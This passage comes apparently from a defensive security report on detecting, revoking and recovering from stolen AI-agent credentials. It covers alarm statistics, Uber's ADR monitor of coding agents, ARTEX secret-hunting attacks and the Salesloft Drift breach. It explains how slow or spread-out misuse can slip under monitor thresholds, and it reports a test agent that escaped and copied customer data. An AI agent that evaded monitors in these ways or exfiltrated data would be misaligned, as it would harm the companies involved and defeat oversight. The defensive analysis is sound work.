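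The other signals require a baseline, a statistical description of the agent's normal behaviour. A baseline is hard to draw up because AI agents are unpredictable, and their behaviour can also change overnight when the provider updates the model or an employee edits the instructions. Widening the baseline to avoid a false alarm at each such change could also let a thief's activity pass as normal. METR's heavy legitimate use helped to hide its attacker for three weeks, and Microsoft learned of the 2023 mail intrusion from a customer.

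An intruder may also use the agent's normal channels. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a laboratory test by the security company Darktrace in which attackers used stolen credentials to control a coding agent. All the traffic went to the model provider's usual address, so the destination did not reveal the attack. Darktrace recommends watching for commands with odd arguments and for an unusual ratio of data sent to data received. The company has not seen the attack outside its laboratory, and the article gives no figures for how often these signals would catch it or raise false alarms.

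### Rare thefts and many alarms

Most of a detector's alarms can be false simply because thefts are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be. The journal version (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the problem with a medical test that is right 99% of the time. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

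Suppose a large ordering service handles 1,000,000 agent actions a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 90% of the malicious actions and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. On an average day, it raises

- 0.9 × 100 = 90 real alarms, and
- 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Only 90 of about 1,090 alarms, or 8%, are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 91 hours a day, the work of more than 11 employees. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 legitimate actions.

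Requiring two separate signals can reduce the false alarms. If a second detector has the same accuracy as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, both would flag 81 malicious actions and only about one legitimate action. Independence is hard to achieve, though. The purchasing agent's monthly stock count leads to many orders at an unusual speed, so it could trigger both detectors.

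It may help more to count the flagged actions for each key. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 agents with about 100 each, and all the malicious ones come from a single stolen key. That key gets about 90 flags in a day. An honest agent gets 0.1 a day on average, and the chance that it gets four or more is about 4 in a million. If the service raises an alarm only at a key's fourth flag in a day, it can expect one false alarm about every 26 days and will almost certainly detect the stolen key.

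This result also assumes that errors are independent, but an honest agent with an unusual new task might get dozens of flags in a morning. A thief who makes one malicious request with each of 100 stolen keys would avoid the alarm. So would a thief who spreads the requests from one key over several months, unless the service carries its count over from one day to the next.

### Adding up small deviations

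A CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, detects a lasting change by adding up deviations that would each look normal. Suppose the purchasing agent sends the ordering service an average of 10 requests an hour during office hours, including stock lookups. The numbers vary randomly around that average. After each hour with *x* requests, the service updates a running sum *S*:

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *x* − 12.5).

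It raises an alarm when *S* reaches 12.5. In an ordinary hour, *x* is usually below 12.5 and *S* stays at or near zero. If a thief raises the rate to exactly 15 an hour, *S* rises by 2.5 each hour and reaches the threshold after five hours. With random variation, detection takes a little longer on average.

Without a thief, these settings cause about one false alarm per 1,000 hours, which is roughly every six months for an agent that works eight hours a day. The table gives approximate averages for different rates of theft.

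| Requests an hour, including the thief's | Hours until the alarm | Extra requests before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 30 |
| 12 | 36 | 70 |
| 11 | 143 | 143 |

The slow thief gets nearly five times as many requests through as the fast one. If each extra request is a $25 order, the fast thief steals about $750 in a day, and the slow one steals about $3,600 over 18 working days. One extra $25 order an hour comes to $200 a day, so a $5,000 daily cap would not stop it.

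The service can make the test more sensitive to slow thefts by subtracting 10.5 instead of 12.5. To keep false alarms at one per 1,000 hours, it must also raise the threshold. The test then takes about 60 hours instead of 143 to detect a thief who adds one request an hour, but about 9 hours instead of 6 to detect one who adds five. The service could also run both tests and accept up to twice as many false alarms.

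The company also needs to exclude the monthly stock count from the sum, because its 40 orders in an hour would set off the alarm every time. If employees approve those orders as a separate batch, the service can exclude them without giving a thief an easy way to avoid detection.

Any such test can miss a thief who adds very few orders. Caps therefore work better alongside an expiry date, which limits how much a thief can spend with one key even if no alarm goes off. If the company replaces the agent's key every five working days, a thief who adds one $25 order an hour can place at most 40 orders, worth $1,000, with each stolen key. But a thief who can also copy the new key can continue.

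### What ADR measured at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that Uber has used for more than ten months. It covers over 7,200 computers on which employees run coding agents, and processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. A program on each computer collects the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. One language model filters out the clearly harmless sessions, and another examines the rest with access to source code, company policies and descriptions of known attacks.

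The researchers tested ADR on 302 tasks, including 42 attacks. It detected 28 of the attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three other detectors each caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms. When the researchers removed ADR's first sorting step, its detection rate rose to about 80%, but it raised two false alarms and cost 29% more to run.

Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%, which would mean up to 140 false alarms a day at 10,000 sessions a day. In actual use at Uber, analysts judged 49% of the alerts that reached them to be false. Another 17% correctly flagged activity that was harmless, mostly Uber's own security staff testing its defences, and 34% flagged real problems. Many of the false alerts came from complex sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase.

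ADR's best result is in catching credentials before they leak. A filter scans each prompt for text that resembles a password or key before the prompt reaches the coding agent. Of the 212 different credentials it flagged, 206 (97.2%) were real, but this figure doesn't show how many it missed. Uber added the filter because the slower monitoring often didn't find a credential until after the credential had left the company's network.

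Preventing a key's exposure can prevent its theft, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the system could recognise a stolen key in use. The closest category in their benchmark is "permission abuse", which includes agents that pose as other agents. The system caught one of the five attacks in that category, but five cases are too few to estimate a detection rate. The results also don't show how long a thief could use an agent's key before somebody noticed.

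ADR would also have trouble detecting such a thief, because it collects data on the company's own computers and a thief with a copied key works elsewhere. The ordering service receives requests from both the agent and the thief, but not the instructions or reasoning behind them. A useful test would therefore have an agent and a thief use the same key at one service for several weeks, and measure how long detection takes and how many false alarms occur when only the agent is active.

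## Revoking a stolen key and recovering from its use

After an alarm, a thief can keep placing orders until an employee or an automatic rule revokes the key and every service that accepts it has received the revocation. The exposure window therefore has four parts, and different measures shorten each of them.

In the earlier example, a thief copies the purchasing agent's key on Monday at 09:00, and the last service stops accepting it 54 hours later. Suppose the thief waits until the office closes and starts using the key at 17:00. On Tuesday at 08:00, the company compares its logs and finds orders that its signer never signed. At 10:00 a manager decides to revoke the key. The ordering service refuses it at once, but the invoice archive keeps accepting it until Wednesday at 15:00.

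| Part of the window | In the example | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft to first use | 8 hours | The thief decides, but the company may find the leak first |
| First use to alarm | 15 hours | Decoys, counters, more frequent log comparisons |
| Alarm to decision | 2 hours | Standing rules and automatic blocks |
| Decision to refusal everywhere | 29 hours | A faster way to tell the services |

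The thief takes nothing during the first eight hours. The bucket holds $500 and refills at $50 an hour, so the thief can order at most $1,350 in the next 17 hours. An hourly log comparison and an immediate decision would have cut that to $550. The archive's delay in refusing the key costs the company no money, but it lets the thief read up to 100 invoices under the cap of 50 a day. If the archive had also refused the key on Tuesday at 10:00, the thief could have read at most 50.

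### Five minutes from search to vault

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. These secrets are passwords that programs use to log in, not signing keys, but a signing key in the same file would have been just as easy to find.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes the fastest case. An attacking agent searched public code, found a leaked secret, and signed in to a company's Microsoft cloud account as one of its applications. It then sent a batch of requests to the company's key vault, a service that stores other secrets. These failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but the agent sent corrected requests about 28 seconds later, and they worked. Data began to leave the vault five minutes after the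 search started.

The theft, the first use and the first loss all fell within those five minutes, so a manager who takes two hours to decide would be far too late. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* notes that a security team could meet a five-minute target for answering alarms and still find the data gone. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that this was a single case, not an average. In another intrusion, the attackers took just under three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

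An automatic rule that blocks an application after a batch of failed vault requests would have had only about 28 seconds to take effect. Legitimate programs also send batches of requests that fail, for example after a software update, so the block would have to be easy to lift.

The timeline omits how long the secret had been on GitHub before the agent searched for it. That period may have been the company's best chance to act, because an owner who finds a leak before a thief does can revoke the key without loss. Most owners seem to miss that chance. Help Net Security reports that more than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sponsored the article, but it tested directly whether the secrets still worked.

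Deleting a leaked credential from a post doesn't make it safe to keep using. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* describes an employee who posted an application's credentials in a public GitHub issue and later edited the post, but the secret remained readable in the edit history. An attacker later used that application's identity to attack the company's cloud account, though Microsoft couldn't confirm that the post was the source. Microsoft advises treating any exposed credential as compromised, revoking or replacing it immediately, and then checking how it has been used.

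### Telling every service

A service can learn in several ways that a key is no longer valid.

A revocation list is a signed list of revoked keys that the issuer publishes regularly. Each service downloads the list and checks every key it receives against it. This takes few computing resources and works while the issuer is offline, but a service that downloaded the list in the morning will accept a key revoked at noon.

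With an online status check, the service checks with the issuer that the key is still valid each time it receives a request. The answer is current, but every request depends on a second system, and the issuer sees which services each agent uses. Many services save time by reusing an answer for a while, which brings back some of the delay in learning that a key has been revoked.

OpenID Shared Signals, a framework from the OpenID Foundation, lets a service subscribe to security events from the system that manages identities. When that system ends a session or changes a credential, it sends each subscriber a signed message that identifies the account and the event. The subscriber checks the signature, acknowledges the message, and decides how to respond. A service can't respond to a message that never arrives, so subscribers can request a test message to check that the connection still works.

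Short expiry needs no message at all. If each credential lasts an hour, the issuer simply stops renewing it.

| Method | Longest delay after the decision | Extra loss at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list, new every six hours | 6 hours | $300 |
| Online check, answer kept for ten minutes | 10 minutes | About $8 |
| Pushed signal | Seconds, if it arrives | Almost nothing |
| Credentials that last one hour | 1 hour | $50 |

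The company can combine pushed signals with short expiry. The signal normally stops the thief within seconds, and if it is lost, the thief has at most an hour.

Tokens that a thief has already obtained with a stolen key may still work after the key is revoked. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* details the cloud attack that Clubic describes. One stolen identity spent about 15.5 hours exploring the account. Another then made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes, and most of the targeted accounts were deleted. Microsoft counted five tokens issued to the second identity, four of which supported the deletions. If a service accepts a one-hour token until it expires, revoking the underlying secret as the deletions begin won't stop any of them. The service has to cancel the tokens as well, though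 it would be far better to intervene during the 15 hours of exploration.

### When nobody can check the key

The status server will sometimes be unreachable, and the ordering service must then either refuse the agent's orders or accept them without checking whether the key has been revoked. Web browsers have traditionally accepted a website's certificate when they could not reach the status server. This keeps websites working during an outage, but an attacker who can block the check can keep using a revoked certificate. Refusing all orders would stop the company's purchasing, as it would when the spending counter is unreachable.

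A time limit on stored answers lets the ordering service keep working through short outages without trusting an old answer indefinitely. Suppose the service may rely on the last good answer for up to an hour and must then refuse. A thief who blocks the status server just after that answer gets one more hour, worth $50 under the bucket. Sharif's payment draft has no such limit.

The choice can also differ between actions. A wrongly accepted $25 order costs little, and the company can often cancel it. But the invoice archive and a package registry should each refuse as soon as their answer is out of date.

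### How much rotation helps

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. It ends the exposure window even if no alarm ever goes off. If the company replaces the key every *P* days and the theft happens at a random moment *t* in that period, the thief has *P* − *t* days left, and the average is

(1/*P*) × ∫₀ᴾ (*P* − *t*) d*t* = *P*/2.

That is 45 days for a key that the company replaces every 90 days and 30 minutes for one it replaces every hour. The table shows the most a thief can take from the purchasing agent's bucket in that time if nobody notices.

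| New key every | Average time left | Loss in that time | Loss if the theft comes right after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | $54,500 | $108,500 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | $4,700 | $8,900 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | $1,100 | $1,700 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | $525 | $550 |

Shortening the interval from 90 days to one day prevents most of the loss. An hourly interval saves another $575 on average, but no schedule reduces the loss below the $500 that was in the bucket at the start.

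The average is correct only if thefts happen at random points in a key's lifetime, which is optimistic. Keys often leak when somebody sets up an agent and pastes a new key into a file that later becomes public. Such a key remains valid for nearly its full lifetime. Services also tend to accept the old key for a while after a change so that requests already in transit don't fail. With a ten-minute overlap, the average for a key replaced every hour rises from 30 minutes to 40.

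Rotating the key fails if the thief still has access to the agent's machine, because the malware that copied the old key can also copy the new one. The company should therefore revoke the old key immediately, rebuild the machine, and only then issue a new key. Even without access to the machine, a thief can get around rotation by stealing the credential that the agent uses to request new keys.

### FlipIt

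FlipIt, a game that van Dijk, Juels, Oprea and Rivest published in 2012, models key rotation against a thief who may steal the key repeatedly. A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a key. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, which represents replacing the key or stealing it. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player learns who was in control only by moving again. Each player gains points at a steady rate while in control, loses a fixed number of points for each move, and tries to maximise their net score.

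Suppose the company replaces the key every *P* hours and the thief steals it every *Q* hours, where *Q* is longer than *P*. Each theft gives the thief *P*/2 hours on average, so the thief controls the key for a fraction *P*/(2*Q*) of the time. With daily replacement and a theft every ten days, this is 5%. If control is worth *v* dollars an hour and a theft costs the thief *C*, stealing pays only if

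*v* × *P*/2 > *C*, or *P* > 2*C*/*v*.

If a company replaces its keys more often than every 2*C*/*v* hours, where *C* is the thief's cost of stealing a key and *v* is the stolen key's hourly value to the thief, theft is unprofitable and a rational attacker gives up. For example, if a theft costs $600 and the stolen key is worth $50 an hour, the limit is 24 hours. The four researchers therefore recommend making key replacement cheap and frequent.

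The bucket changes this result because the thief gets a lump sum as well as an hourly income. The thief expects up to $500 + $50 × *P*/2 from each theft, which is below $600 only if *P* is less than four hours. If stealing the key costs less than $500, no rotation schedule makes the theft unprofitable, so the company has to make the bucket smaller or the key harder to steal. For a thief who is already on the machine, *C* is close to zero, so the limit is close to zero too.

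The timing of key changes matters as well as their frequency. If the key changes every midnight, a thief who knows this can steal it at 00:01 and have it for almost the whole day. In FlipIt, changing the key at random times works better against an attacker who can find out when it last changed, while a regular schedule with a secret starting time works better against one who can't. A real thief can usually find out, because the service stops accepting the old key.

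### Closing the other ways in

A thief who has stolen one key usually goes on to gain other access. In some of the intrusions that Microsoft analysed in November 2026, the attackers added their own credentials to an application and gave it the Global Administrator role, as @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* reports. Replacing only the original secret would have left the attackers with a more powerful one. After any theft, the company therefore has to look for keys, accounts and permissions created since the earliest time the thief could have had the key.

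The company also has to cancel whatever the key has authorised, which for the purchasing agent includes access tokens, open sessions and any child agents. A child agent created by the thief could still use a service that checks only the child's own certificate. On a blockchain, the company has to set any standing allowance to zero and use up the serial number of any unsubmitted transfer before the thief submits it.

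A thief may also have stolen other secrets that the key could read. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the attackers who searched GitHub went on to steal vault secrets, storage keys and AI service keys. Each of these has its own exposure window, which stays open after the first secret is revoked. Replacing them all in a hurry can cause outages, so it helps to record which programs use which secret before a theft happens.

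### Telling genuine signatures from forged ones

Once the service refuses the key, the company still has to identify what the thief signed. For orders placed while the stolen key still worked, it can compare the signer's log with the service's log. Documents that turn up later are harder to check, because whoever holds the key can write any date on them. If somebody presents a supply contract with the agent's valid signature and last month's date, the thief may have signed it yesterday.

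A trusted timestamp shows that a document was signed before the theft. When the agent signs a contract, it sends a fingerprint of the signed document to an independent authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. The thief can get a timestamp too but can't backdate it, so the company can honour contracts timestamped before the theft and investigate the rest. An order sent straight to the ordering service doesn't need a trusted timestamp, because the service records when the order arrived.

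Forward-secure signatures give similar protection without an outside authority. Bellare and Miner (1999) defined such schemes formally and constructed one. The public key stays the same for years, but the signing key changes each period, here each day:

*s*₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = *f*(*s*ᵢ),

where *f* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. After computing the new key, the signer erases the old one. Each signature includes its day number, and the check fails if the key and the number don't match. A thief who copies Monday's key can compute Tuesday's and all later ones, but not Sunday's. Every valid signature marked Sunday or earlier is therefore genuine, provided that the old keys don't survive in a backup.

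Neither method helps with signatures made after the theft, and both depend on knowing when the theft happened. If the company knows only that the machine was clean on Friday evening, it should treat everything signed since then as doubtful. That may include many genuine orders, which the company can identify from the signer's log if the thief couldn't write to it.

### Undoing the damage

Revoking a stolen key prevents further actions but doesn't reverse completed ones. The Agent Control Protocol has the same limit because Fernandez places all its checks before an action takes effect. The purchasing company can cancel fraudulent orders until the supplier ships them. After that, recovery depends on the supplier's goodwill, the bank or an insurer.

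Some systems allow fuller recovery if the owner has prepared them. In the seven-minute cloud attack, resource locks and storage-level deletion protection blocked some of the deletions. The attacker also tried to disable the means of recovery, so such protection has to be set up so that the stolen key can't be used to remove it.

Nothing can restore the secrecy of data once it has been copied. Help Net Security reports that when a researcher's test agent escaped and copied customer data from the software company WorkOS, the researcher deleted the data and told the company so. WorkOS could replace its credentials, but it had to rely on the researcher's word that the customer data was gone, and a criminal's word would be less reliable.

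### The tier at which the agent returns

After a theft, the agent returns with a new key, and the company or the shop must decide what limits to give it. Sharif's payment draft requires that key rotation not reset an agent's trust. This is sensible for scheduled rotation. If each new key put the agent back at L1, an agent that changed its key daily could never spend more than $50 a day, and operators would stop rotating keys.

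The rule that a new key keeps the old key's level is less convincing after a theft. If the purchasing agent had to start again at L1, it would need 21 days to get back to L3. It orders $800 of supplies each working day, and employees would have to place about $6,750 of those orders by hand in that time. That is a real burden on an honest owner, but keeping the old level is safe only if the cause of the theft is gone. If the malware is still on the machine, the thief gets the same large cap with the new key.

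The record may also be wrong, because the thief's successful orders may have raised the agent's score and any odd ones may have lowered it. It would be fairer to keep the record up to the earliest possible time of theft and delete everything after that.

The most dangerous case is a rotation requested by the thief. If a signature from the old key is enough to register a new one, the thief can register their own key, inherit the agent's trust level, and lock the real agent out. The trust authority should require the owner to approve the rotation with a separate key. It could keep the agent's full trust level after a scheduled rotation but lower it after a reported theft.

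The purchasing company could let one of its own agents return as a routine buyer with a cap of $100 a day. The agent would regain its old limits once someone had found out how the key leaked, rebuilt the machine and checked for new credentials. A fixed waiting period would be simpler, but a thief could wait for it to end.

### Who decides to revoke

An automatic rule can decide in well under a second, and in Ghifiardi's test a gateway refused an attacker within 303 milliseconds. A person takes longer but makes fewer foolish mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss while waiting for a person, and *F* the cost of revoking an honest agent's key. Automatic revocation is better on average if *p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means

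*p* > *F*/(*L* + *F*).

Suppose a needless revocation costs the purchasing company $100 in delayed orders and staff time to replace the key. During office hours an employee can respond within 30 minutes, so waiting for one costs $25 if the key has been stolen, and revoking immediately is worthwhile only if the alarm is at least 80% likely to be real. At 5 p.m., with nobody back until 9 a.m., waiting costs $800 and the threshold falls to 11%.

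The figures are different for a key to an expensive AI model. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that in some thefts the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. At that rate, 30 minutes of misuse costs about $2,100, and automatic revocation saves more than it costs if at least one alarm in 20 is real.

The company doesn't have to choose between full revocation and doing nothing. It can match the response to the evidence.

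| Evidence | Automatic response | Who lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual volume or timing | Smaller bucket, no access to the archive | One employee, or it lapses after a day |
| Use of a canary credential | Block for 15 minutes, or until morning at night | One employee |
| An order missing from the signer's log | Revoke the key and its tokens at every service | Two employees, who issue a new key |

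A lower tier is a poor response when a single request can do all the harm, such as reading a master secret. The service should block such requests at the slightest suspicion and investigate afterward.

Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol includes a temporary block called a cooldown. During a cooldown, the checkpoint refuses the agent's requests without calculating a risk score, so each refusal takes about 78 nanoseconds instead of more than 700. This helps a service flooded with requests from a stolen key. But the cooldown applies to the agent's identity, so it also blocks the legitimate agent.

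### Salesloft Drift

A theft in August 2025 shows what happens when a provider has to revoke everything at once. Drift, an AI chat agent from the company Salesloft, talks to visitors on its customers' websites. It held OAuth tokens for the customers' accounts at other services, mainly Salesforce, so that it could store what it learned there. Attackers stole these tokens from Drift's cloud environment and, according to Google's threat analysts, used them between 8 and 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google said more than 700 organisations may have been affected. The intrusion into Cloudflare's Salesforce account was part of the same campaign.

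On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active tokens for the Drift connection, 12 days after the first known use and two days after the last export that Google reported. This was too late to protect the data already taken, but it stopped the attackers from using the same tokens again.

The revocation cut off every customer who used the connection, even if no attacker had touched their account, and they had to reconnect Drift by hand. A narrower revocation would have spared many of them, but only if Salesloft had known which tokens were safe. A week later, Google found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Salesforce then disabled its connections with Salesloft's products, and in early September Salesloft took Drift offline.

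Customers also had to revoke their own secrets. The exported records included support cases where people had pasted passwords and access keys, and the attackers searched for these. Cloudflare searched its stolen data and found 104 of its API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity with any of them but replaced them all.
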